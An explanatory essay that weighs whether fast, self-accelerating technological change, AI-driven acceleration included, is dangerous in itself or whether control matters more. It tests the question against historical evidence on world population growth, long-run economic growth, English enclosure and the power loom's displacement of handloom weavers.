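# Is Rapid, Self-Accelerating Technological Change Dangerous in Itself? The Arguments and the Historical Evidence

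## The question and the arguments on each side

Self-accelerating technological change is change whose results speed up further change of the same kind. Precise machine tools, for instance, help engineers make even more precise ones. Most of the current debate concerns AI systems that help build better AI systems. This loop could end in a runaway rise in ability, or "intelligence explosion". According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good foresaw the loop in the 1950s and 1960s.

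Some writers argue that rapid, self-accelerating technological change is dangerous, whoever controls it, when it outpaces human response time (the speed argument). Response time is the time from the first sign of a problem until a correction takes effect, including the time needed to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Critics respond that outcomes depend more on who makes decisions about a technology, and in whose interest, than on how fast it develops (the control argument).

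### Four things called speed

People on both sides use the word "speed" for four different quantities. One is the speed of invention, or how long it takes to get from one working version of a technology to a much better one. In discussions of AI, this usually means the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosophers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

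The speed of spread is how quickly a technology moves from its inventors into general use and changes how people work and live. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman distinguishes this from technical acceleration. He writes that new technology often, but by no means necessarily, encourages new forms of social organisation.

Speed of operation is how fast a device acts once someone switches it on. A decades-old machine that is hardly improving can still act too quickly for its operator to intervene.

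The last quantity is the date of arrival, or how soon the technology first appears. This is not strictly a rate, but people who complain that a technology is coming "too fast" often mean that it will arrive before they are ready. It is independent of the other quantities, since a technology can arrive early and then improve slowly, or arrive late and improve within weeks. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare before trouble begins, while fast invention, spread or operation leaves less time to respond once it has begun.

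### The speed argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument step by step in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). In paraphrase, its premises are:

1. Advances in AI may produce very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
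2. Faster change reduces people's control over what happens, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement in them is negligible.
4. If humans do not take a continuing part in choosing the future, the future will probably be bad by human standards.

Only the first premise is specific to AI, so the rest of the argument would also apply to another self-accelerating technology.

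The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Grace and her co-authors have in mind the ordinary ways people keep themselves safe: spotting problems while they are small, adjusting course, preparing for problems they can foresee, and understanding a situation before choosing a response. They compare this to stopping a car. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. A driver who takes one second to react at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres before touching the pedal, and even perfect brakes would not reduce those 30 metres.

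The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had already used the car to make the same point about speed of operation. He argued that people can in principle criticise and correct any machine they build, but that their criticism comes too late if understanding the machine takes longer than the machine takes to do its work. He added that being able to stop something is useless without knowing that one should. A patient with locomotor ataxia, for example, has sound muscles but cannot stand, because the patient can no longer sense the body's position. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the factory on any day of those six months, but did not know it was necessary.

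The argument for slower invention depends on what people could learn in the extra time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is safer partly because researchers would by then know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their safety work several times more valuable. They also expect concern to spread through society, perhaps producing hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, makes a related point about warning signs, which are small or early failures that reveal a danger before it can do irreversible harm. If highly capable systems arrive soon after the first such failures, people may not learn from them in time. These arguments suggest that extra time would help, assuming people used it.

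The American sociologist William F. Ogburn raised an older and more general version of the worry in 1922, when he introduced the idea of "cultural lag". He argued that tools, machines and other material things change first and that the customs, laws and institutions fitted to them change later, with a period of maladjustment in between. He gave the example of American forests, which settlers had good reason to clear when trees were plentiful and people few. People kept clearing them after those conditions had changed, and Ogburn estimated that conservation policy came at least a quarter of a century late. He also thought that material change was accelerating, so that the lags would pile up.

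Ogburn admitted that he could not date the start or end of the forestry lag exactly. The start was especially hard to date because it required judging when Americans ought to have acted. Later critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's reception, argues that it lasted so long because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Any measurement of response time involves the same difficulty. A historian who dates the "first sign" of a problem to an obscure early paper will find a much longer delay than one who dates it to the first public alarm.

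AI Impacts lists five counterarguments to its own four premises. First, AI may not accelerate progress much more than other kinds of technology do. Second, AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. Third, deliberate steering may have little effect on whether civilisations survive, in which case losing it would do less harm than the fourth premise implies. Fourth, the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone who predicts it has a heavy burden of proof, heavier than for a smaller catastrophe. Fifth, the argument seems to support worry about a great many technologies, without clearly distinguishing the ones that deserve it.

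Of these objections, the one about picking out the right technologies can be tested most directly against the historical record. If pace is dangerous in itself, fast transitions should on the whole have gone worse than slow ones. Because detection and response can also get faster, pace alone cannot be the right quantity to measure.

### Uneven acceleration and response time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, presents a thought experiment that compresses the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first footprints on the moon in mid-1929. After the colonial empires dissolve, thirty newly independent states with written constitutions form within a year.

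If everything ran ten times faster, including thought, conversation and parliamentary debate, the acceleration would not matter, because the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But people do not speed up along with their machines, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. The paper therefore offers a second comparison, in which a century of technological change happens at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison illustrates uneven acceleration, in which some processes speed up while others, such as human thought and lawmaking, do not.

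Research would also accelerate unevenly. The paper predicts that AI would bring the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A fast field might then produce a danger whose remedy depends on a slow one. AI advisers could help people make better and faster decisions, but according to the paper, human brains and institutional schedules would still limit them. The paper concludes that accelerated progress would bring distinctive difficulties because human decisions would struggle to keep up, but it does not claim that such progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

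"Keeping up" can be measured by how much a harm grows between its first sign and its correction. If the harm doubles every *d* months and the response takes *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*) in that time.

| Response time *T* (months) | Doubling time *d* (months) | *T/d* | Growth of the harm before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 1 | 2 times |
| 24 | 6 | 4 | 16 times |
| 24 | 4 | 6 | 64 times |
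| 24 | 2 | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 64 times |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |

A two-year response is adequate for a harm that doubles every two years but far too slow for one that doubles every two months, which would grow 4,096-fold in that time. How much the harm grows before the response depends only on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. Cutting the response time to twelve months would limit the growth to 64-fold, and so would slowing the harm to a doubling every four months. Since responding twice as fast limits the harm as much as halving the speed of change, someone who accepts the speed argument in full could still prefer to put effort into better monitoring and quicker decisions rather than delay.

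The same formula gives a time limit. If a harm becomes irreversible at 100 times its original size, it reaches that point after about 6.6 doublings. That takes a little over 13 months if the harm doubles every two months, and more than 13 years if it doubles every two years.

Speeding up some stages of the response helps only up to a point. Suppose a response takes 24 months, with six months each for noticing a harm, understanding it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. If instruments and AI systems made noticing and understanding instantaneous, the response would take 12 months, and a harm that doubles every two months would grow 64-fold instead of 4,096-fold. That is a very large improvement, but the remaining growth would all happen while people decide and act.

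The formula does not fit the many harms that grow steadily instead of doubling, level off, or happen all at once. Nor does it fit corrections that slow a harm without ending it. It also treats *d* as constant, whereas in self-accelerating change *d* shrinks during the response. If a harm first doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, it has grown eightfold after 21 months. At a constant doubling time of twelve months, it would have grown only about 3.4 times. An official who plans for such a harm using the pace measured at its first sign will underestimate how much it will grow.

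### The control argument and the exposure argument

The simplest version of the control argument is that who controls a technology matters more than how fast it changes. In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, slowing the technology while leaving it in the same hands would delay the harm without much reducing it, and the remedies are transparency and accountability for the companies.

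This version can be partly restated in terms of response time. Deciding to act is one stage of the response, and people who profit from a harm have reasons to delay that decision by hiding the first signs or disputing what they mean. Even a harm that doubles only every two years grows 32-fold if they can delay a correction for ten years. The restatement does not cover the case in which the people in charge see the harm and want the thing that causes it. Extra time does not help there, because nobody with the power to correct the harm considers it a problem.

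Another version is that those in control choose the speed. Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that society is on a fixed path and can decide only how fast to move along it. They described the race to build ever larger systems as a set of decisions driven by profit. If so, people who want to change the pace must first change who decides or what the deciders stand to gain. This is a good reason not to treat speed as inevitable, but it does not show that speed is harmless, since a driver who chooses to speed still needs a longer distance to stop. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a newsletter article from the same dispute, called the criticisms of the letter good and necessary but still backed a brief pause, arguing that AI might soon change faster than society could process.

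Another version of the argument reverses cause and effect, holding that speed changes who is in control. Scheuerman applies this to constitutions. Political thinkers since Montesquieu have expected legislatures to deliberate, which takes time, and executives to act quickly. In a society where problems need rapid answers, one would therefore expect power to shift towards presidents and ministers, and slow procedures, such as amending the United States Constitution, to lose out. As few as thirteen of the ninety-nine state legislative chambers can block an amendment, and Franklin Roosevelt rejected that route for the New Deal, saying the country no longer had "the luxury of twenty-year lags".

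Scheuerman has doubts about his own argument. He writes that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration has enlarged executive power. Modern executives consist of many competing offices and are often slow, as are most dictatorships. Modern communications also allow large numbers of people to deliberate far faster than they could in the eighteenth century.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies similar reasoning to AI. If improvements in software alone could drive the acceleration, the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control it, and the leader might pull so far ahead that power ended up in one country or even one company. An acceleration that also needed better chips would give influence to the countries that make them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed new factories, mines and power stations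 would start more slowly and spread power most widely, although it might favour authoritarian states that can build up industry quickly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to leave more actors with power, since competitors would have time to catch up, but they are unsure whether this is good overall. On this reasoning, the two arguments are compatible, because speed causes harm through its effect on who has control.

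The exposure argument is that slow progress can be more dangerous than fast progress because it prolongs a period of danger. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

### What evidence could separate them

The most informative comparison would be between cases in which control is similar but speed differs. The speed argument would gain support if similar governments and firms handled slow changes well and fast ones badly, and if the difference followed the ratio of response time to doubling time. The control argument can be tested by comparing similar technologies that spread at a similar pace. If the argument is right, their outcomes should differ according to who decided about them and who gained. A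 slow change that did great harm would also count against any claim that time is sufficient for safety. For the exposure argument, the relevant cases are those in which delay itself caused deaths or prolonged a danger.

Clean comparisons of either kind are likely to be rare. If those in control choose the speed, or if speed determines who is in control, the two will tend to vary together. A historian who finds fast change, concentrated power and a bad outcome in one place then cannot easily tell whether the speed or the concentration of power caused the outcome. A handful of cases is too few to settle this statistically, but historians can use them to trace how a harm came about, and in particular whether people failed to correct it because they ran out of time or because those able to act did not want to.

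The historical record also has a bias that no choice of cases removes, because we can study only transitions that humanity survived. Suppose ten past transitions had each carried a 10% chance of ending the human species. The chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%, and the survivors would see ten survivals out of ten, just as they would if the risk had been zero. A record without extinctions is therefore very weak evidence that fast change cannot cause one. The record is much better evidence about smaller disasters, which leave witnesses, and about near misses, where someone recorded how much time was left.

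## World population, growth that accelerated itself and then slowed

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure self-accelerating change in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He relied mainly on coal, and roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from it doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He also used the power of steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and Adams halved that figure for each earlier decade to arrive at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. He had no figures for the centuries before 1800 and supposed a doubling every 25 or 50 years.

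These numbers support less than Adams concluded from them. He based the steamship series on a single observation and calculated the rest. Coal power that doubles every ten years for sixty years is growing at a constant percentage rate, so the only evidence of acceleration is the comparison with earlier centuries, whose rates Adams had guessed. He did describe a feedback, however. The number of people searching for new sources of power had risen from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and each great invention sped up others. He thought that such a law would hold however inconvenient it was for people, and that the mind, which had kept up so far, "would need to jump".

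World population provides a far longer series than coal, and its growth did eventually relax.

### A formula that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of what the world population was at different dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and wanted a formula that fitted them.

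Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate might rise with its size. If the growth rate is proportional to the population *N*, then

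d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

where *c* is a constant. The solution is *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*), in which *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Under the formula, population doubles each time half of the time remaining before *t*₀ passes. A hundred years before *t*₀, the next three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the intervals keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it becomes enormous but never reaches infinity. Ord has since used hyperbolic growth equations to study intelligence explosions.

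When von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a slightly more general version to their data, they obtained

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures for 1900 to 1990 come from the series in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the 2020 figure is a rounded United Nations estimate, and the last comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

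| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| October 2026 | about 2,100 | about 8.3 |

The first two rows test very little, because the formula's constants were fitted to data up to 1958. The 1990 row is a real forecast, made thirty years ahead, and it was off by only 6%. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that even in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, the actual population was ahead of the formula's schedule. The formula then failed completely. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the failure to the 1990s and notes that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016.

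Growth began to slow much earlier. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula's rate was only about 1.7%. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, while the formula's rate kept climbing, reaching 2.7% by 1990. The total stayed above the curve for so long because fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it ahead. Anyone who checked the forecast against the total alone would have thought it correct for about twenty years after growth stopped accelerating.

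The exact date was a joke, since the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) points out that von Foerster and his colleagues looked forward to a control mechanism that would hold population steady. They called it a "peoplo-stat" and wanted it to bring the average family down to just above two children. The measures they listed included heavy taxation of larger families.

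### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster's group fitted the data well but only sketched a cause. The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in 1993, starting from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough at once, even though only one at a time can use a particular plough, and inventing it takes no more effort for a billion people than for a thousand. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

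In this loop, more people produce more ideas, and better ideas let the same land yield more food. For most of history, extra food led to more people instead of higher living standards, because population grew until income per person fell back to the level at which population held steady. The larger population then produced ideas even faster.

In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology equals *g* times the population, where *g* is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, where 1 − α is land's share of production. If that share is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 10% better eventually supports about 33% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, as von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed.

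Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his data, growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. The relationship also temporarily did not hold when the Mongol conquests and the Black Death cut the population.

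A correlation between two rising quantities could have some other cause. Technology might, for example, have accelerated by itself, regardless of population. Kremer replies that to match the historical pattern, such a process would have had to speed up about eightfold each time the level of technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise that way.

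His more striking test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. These were the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500, when European voyages had begun to reconnect them.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
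|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 probability that the five regions would fall into this order by chance.

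The test is clever, but it compares only five regions, and they differed in climate and in the supply of plants and animals suitable for farming as well as in size. Tasmania may have been as densely populated as mainland Australia, which Kremer attributes to the mainland's deserts. His model, fitted to the Old World, predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The evidence supports the direction of the feedback better than it supports the precise equation.

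### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

These figures could reflect a smooth curve or, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed, exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Hanson fitted this second pattern to estimates of total world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, it was heading for a doubling every 6.3 years once a long transition was complete.

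Hanson's model of three growth modes fitted the record with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But his model also has more adjustable numbers, which always improve a fit. Each mode had been more than a hundred times faster than the last, and he calculated that another such jump, perhaps within a century, would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. That forecast rests on two or three earlier jumps, and in the abstract of a later version Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" it. He also put the doubling time of world output at about 15 years and falling, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

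David Roodman returned to the smooth curve in a 2020 analysis of world output from 10,000 BC onwards for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He added randomness to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift everything that followed. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but in simulations starting from 2019, output almost always became infinite. The median date for this was 2047, give or take 16 years.

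Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, just as von Foerster did not believe population would. He points out that inventions take time to spread and that the equation leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that growth could exhaust, one simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply.

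His own checks also count against a single smooth curve. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's simulations based only on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of what earlier data implied, while the four figures since 1990 were low.

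Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this literature, doubts that anyone can establish the earlier trend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration, and thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

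In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to change whether growth appears faster before or after that year, and he thought the real errors could easily be larger. But he argued that discarding the figures from the year 1 to 1500 also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against steady acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve implies. In the better data after 1500, growth keeps accelerating, and a series of separate exponentials fits badly. He also considered steady acceleration the simpler hypothesis.

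Christiano's reply shows that weak data do not refute steady acceleration, but such data do not establish it either. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed only that the period since the Industrial Revolution has been much shorter than earlier phases and has had far faster growth. This uncertainty affects how much time people might have to respond. Under steady acceleration, shortening doubling times give some notice of what is coming, but if growth jumps from one rate to another, the recent trend may give very little.

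### Why the acceleration ended

Kremer explains the slowdown with the same feedback loop he used to explain the acceleration. Because population can grow only so fast, technology eventually grew faster than population as it sped up, and income per person began to rise. Among poor families, higher income had meant more surviving children. At higher incomes the effect reversed, and Kremer lists several likely reasons. Higher wages meant that parents gave up more income for the time they spent raising children, particularly women as their earning power rose. Parents and children also had more education, and the pattern of support between generations changed.

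Output kept growing but no longer produced a matching increase in population, which broke the feedback loop. Kremer stresses that population growth fell below its old trend because incomes rose, not because of war, epidemic or tyranny. His statistical evidence for a break was weak because he had only two data points after 1960. The later evidence is much clearer, as the growth rate has halved since 1968.

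On this account, nobody planned the slowdown in population growth, and it was not a response to danger. No authority controlled the pace of growth, which resulted from the decisions of hundreds of millions of families, most of them presumably thinking about their own circumstances. Some governments did try to reduce births, China's most forcefully, and Kremer's account does not measure how much their policies contributed to the slowdown. But the global growth rate had peaked more than a decade before China introduced its one-child policy in 1980.

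The case therefore counts against the idea that self-accelerating change must continue until it causes a catastrophe or someone stops it, but it is much weaker evidence that such change is safe. At the 1968 peak growth rate, population would double in about 33 years, so if a slowdown took 30 years to take effect, population would roughly double in the meantime. A process that doubled every two years would double 15 times during the same delay, growing more than 30,000-fold.

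The slowdown also depended on people being the source of new ideas, and on richer people having fewer children. Open Philanthropy, in a separate report on AI and growth, notes that if machines could replace human labour very effectively, more capital would produce more output, and so more capital, without more births. Most standard growth models then predict explosive growth. A different self-accelerating process would need something else to slow it, and past growth figures may not show whether such a limit exists. Eight years before population growth peaked, von Foerster and his colleagues closely fitted almost two thousand years of population data with a formula that included nothing to slow growth.

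## Enclosure and the power loom in England

Population growth slowed without anyone deciding that it should, but the social theorist Karl Polanyi was interested in changes that governments slow on purpose. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that the rate of a change is "often of no less importance than the direction". He thought a government could often control how fast an economy changes, even if it couldn't choose the direction. In his account, whether the change does harm depends on how its rate compares with the rate at which people can adjust. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* remarks that this is almost a mathematical model. It resembles the ratio of response time to doubling time, except that the response time here is how long people who have lost their living take to find another.

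### The Tudor laws against enclosure

In much of medieval England, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and grazed their animals on common land. Enclosure replaced these with separate hedged fields, each under one holder's control. According to Polanyi, enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and where owners kept growing crops, employment did not fall and the food supply grew. Enclosure did harm when lords turned ploughland into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. Lords pulled down houses and took over commons that the poor had long regarded as theirs, and some villages emptied.

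From the 1490s or earlier until the 1640s, the Crown tried to prevent this depopulation. Enforcing the policy was politically dangerous. Lord Protector Somerset, who governed for the boy king Edward VI, denounced enclosure, and his opponents accused him of encouraging Kett's Rebellion of 1549, in which several thousand peasants died. He lost power and was later executed. The policy ended with the Civil War, which strengthened a Parliament that sided with the enclosers.

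Polanyi regarded enclosure as economic progress, since it supplied wool to a cloth industry that later led to cotton manufacturing, and he did not think the Crown could or should have stopped it. He claimed that the Tudors and early Stuarts slowed it until it became "socially bearable". A family that lost its land might live by spinning or weaving wool at home, but only if that work had already reached its district. If pasture spread faster than cottage industry, the family would have nothing to live on in the meantime.

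The older historians whom Polanyi cites thought the policy had failed. H. de B. Gibbins called the laws "utterly vain" in 1895, and James Gairdner argued that Parliament would not have kept repeating them if they had worked. John Hales, a Tudor supporter of the policy, complained that enclosers packed juries with their own servants. A lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. Polanyi replied that a policy that fails to stop a trend may still slow it. This is correct, but it does not show that these laws did so. He gives no estimate of how fast enclosure would have gone without them, and concedes that they never seemed to have obstructed it seriously.

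England may also have absorbed the change for other reasons. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the agricultural share of the English population fell from about three quarters in 1500 to 45% on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, while the share who lived in the countryside but did not farm rose from less than a fifth to 32%. He attributes much of the new work to overseas trade and empire. This supports Polanyi's view of what displaced people need more than his praise of the Tudors, because new livelihoods did appear over two and a half centuries, but the Crown may have had little to do with it.

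### How cheap yarn led to the power loom

Polanyi thought that by the Industrial Revolution, English statesmen had forgotten that government could slow a harmful change. The best-documented victims of that period are the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. At first they benefited from machines that spun raw cotton into yarn, the step before weaving. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780 and 300 hours with those of about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and manufacturers needed many more weavers to turn it into cloth.

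The result was a "golden age" for weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its 1770s ratio to building labourers' pay. He argues that these high earnings made it worth replacing weavers with machines. Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the project without producing a commercially viable machine. The first loom to succeed commercially, patented by William Horrocks in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. But factory owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they employed women at lower pay than handloom weavers earned. Another machine, which stiffened the yarn with flour paste before weaving, let one worker and an assistant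 tend two looms.

Allen's cost model puts the break-even speed of such a loom at 33 picks a minute, very close to what Horrocks achieved. If weavers' wages had stayed at their 1770s level relative to labourers' wages, handwoven cloth would have been cheaper, and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to compete. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820, so the weavers' higher relative wages brought their replacement forward by nearly two decades. This is a form of self-accelerating change, in which one invention created the shortage of weavers that made the next invention profitable. Looms kept improving after 1820, reaching about 100 picks a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

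### The collapse of a trade

The table combines Allen's figures for looms, weavers and cloth with the weekly wages that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the statistician George Wood. There were 240 pence in a pound.

| Year | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Handloom weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 | – |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 | – |
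| 1806 | hundreds | 0% | 184,000 | 240 pence |
| 1812 | 2,400 | 1% | 208,000 | – |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 10% | 240,000 | 99 pence |
| 1832 | 100,000 | 55% | 227,000 | 75 pence (1830) |
| 1845 | 225,000 | 95% | 60,000 | – |
| 1850 | 249,627 | 97% | 43,000 | – |
| 1860 | 400,000 | 100% | 10,000 | – |

Between 1812 and 1832 the number of power looms doubled about every 3.7 years. Weavers lost most of their income well before their trade disappeared. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so its witnesses had some reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

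The timing of the fall in weavers' wages only partly fits the idea that machines caused it. By 1820 their money wage had fallen 59% from its 1806 level, yet power looms were weaving only a tenth of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall to the growing use of the looms. Allen dates the worst of the wage collapse to the 1820s, which fits the spread of power looms better. Part of the earlier fall probably came from an oversupply of weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820 while pay was falling. War and its aftermath also disrupted trade, and the power loom then made it impossible for wages to recover.

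It is more puzzling that so many people stayed in weaving. There were as many weavers in 1831 as in 1820. If weavers worked for forty years, their ages were evenly spread and nobody new joined after 1820, retirement alone would have cut their number by a quarter, to 180,000, by 1830. The lack of any decline implies that tens of thousands of people, many of them presumably weavers' children, were still entering the trade after its pay had collapsed.

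Some weavers stayed in handloom weaving because they valued their independence. At home a family worked together and chose its own hours, and many weavers regarded entering a mill as a fall in status. Other work was also scarce. In 1820 power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, many of them women and children, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, enclosure had also reduced the common land available to anyone who wanted to return to farming. Factory work of all kinds expanded quickly only from the 1820s, so in Polanyi's terms the adjustment lagged about twenty years behind the change.

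### Protest and the state's reply

The people affected noticed these changes. In 1808, when power looms still wove almost none of the country's cloth, the House of Commons rejected a bill to set a minimum wage for weavers. According to Allen, Parliament awarded Cartwright £10,000 the next year for infringements of his loom patents.

The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They first attacked stocking frames, a type of knitting machine that was already two centuries old. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut wages. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work, and in Lancashire in 1812 crowds attacked mills that used power looms. The government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected districts, and Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death.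 Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813 for murder and other crimes connected with the attacks.

At the time of the Lancashire attacks, power looms wove about 1% of British cotton cloth. People had therefore noticed the problem, the first stage of the response, while the machines were still rare. When the parliamentary committee reported in 1835, there were 45 times as many power looms, and they wove 71% of the cloth. Parliament still did not legislate to support the weavers' earnings.

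Economists recognised the danger of machinery later than weavers did. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then added a chapter to his main book in 1821 saying that he had changed his mind. They think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, although they have found no single moment of conversion. His first view was reasonable given what he had seen. After riots against spinning machines in 1779, protest had died down because the growing cotton trade, including weaving, offered other work. Many economists assumed that every later machine would be as painless, and this delayed their recognition of the danger.

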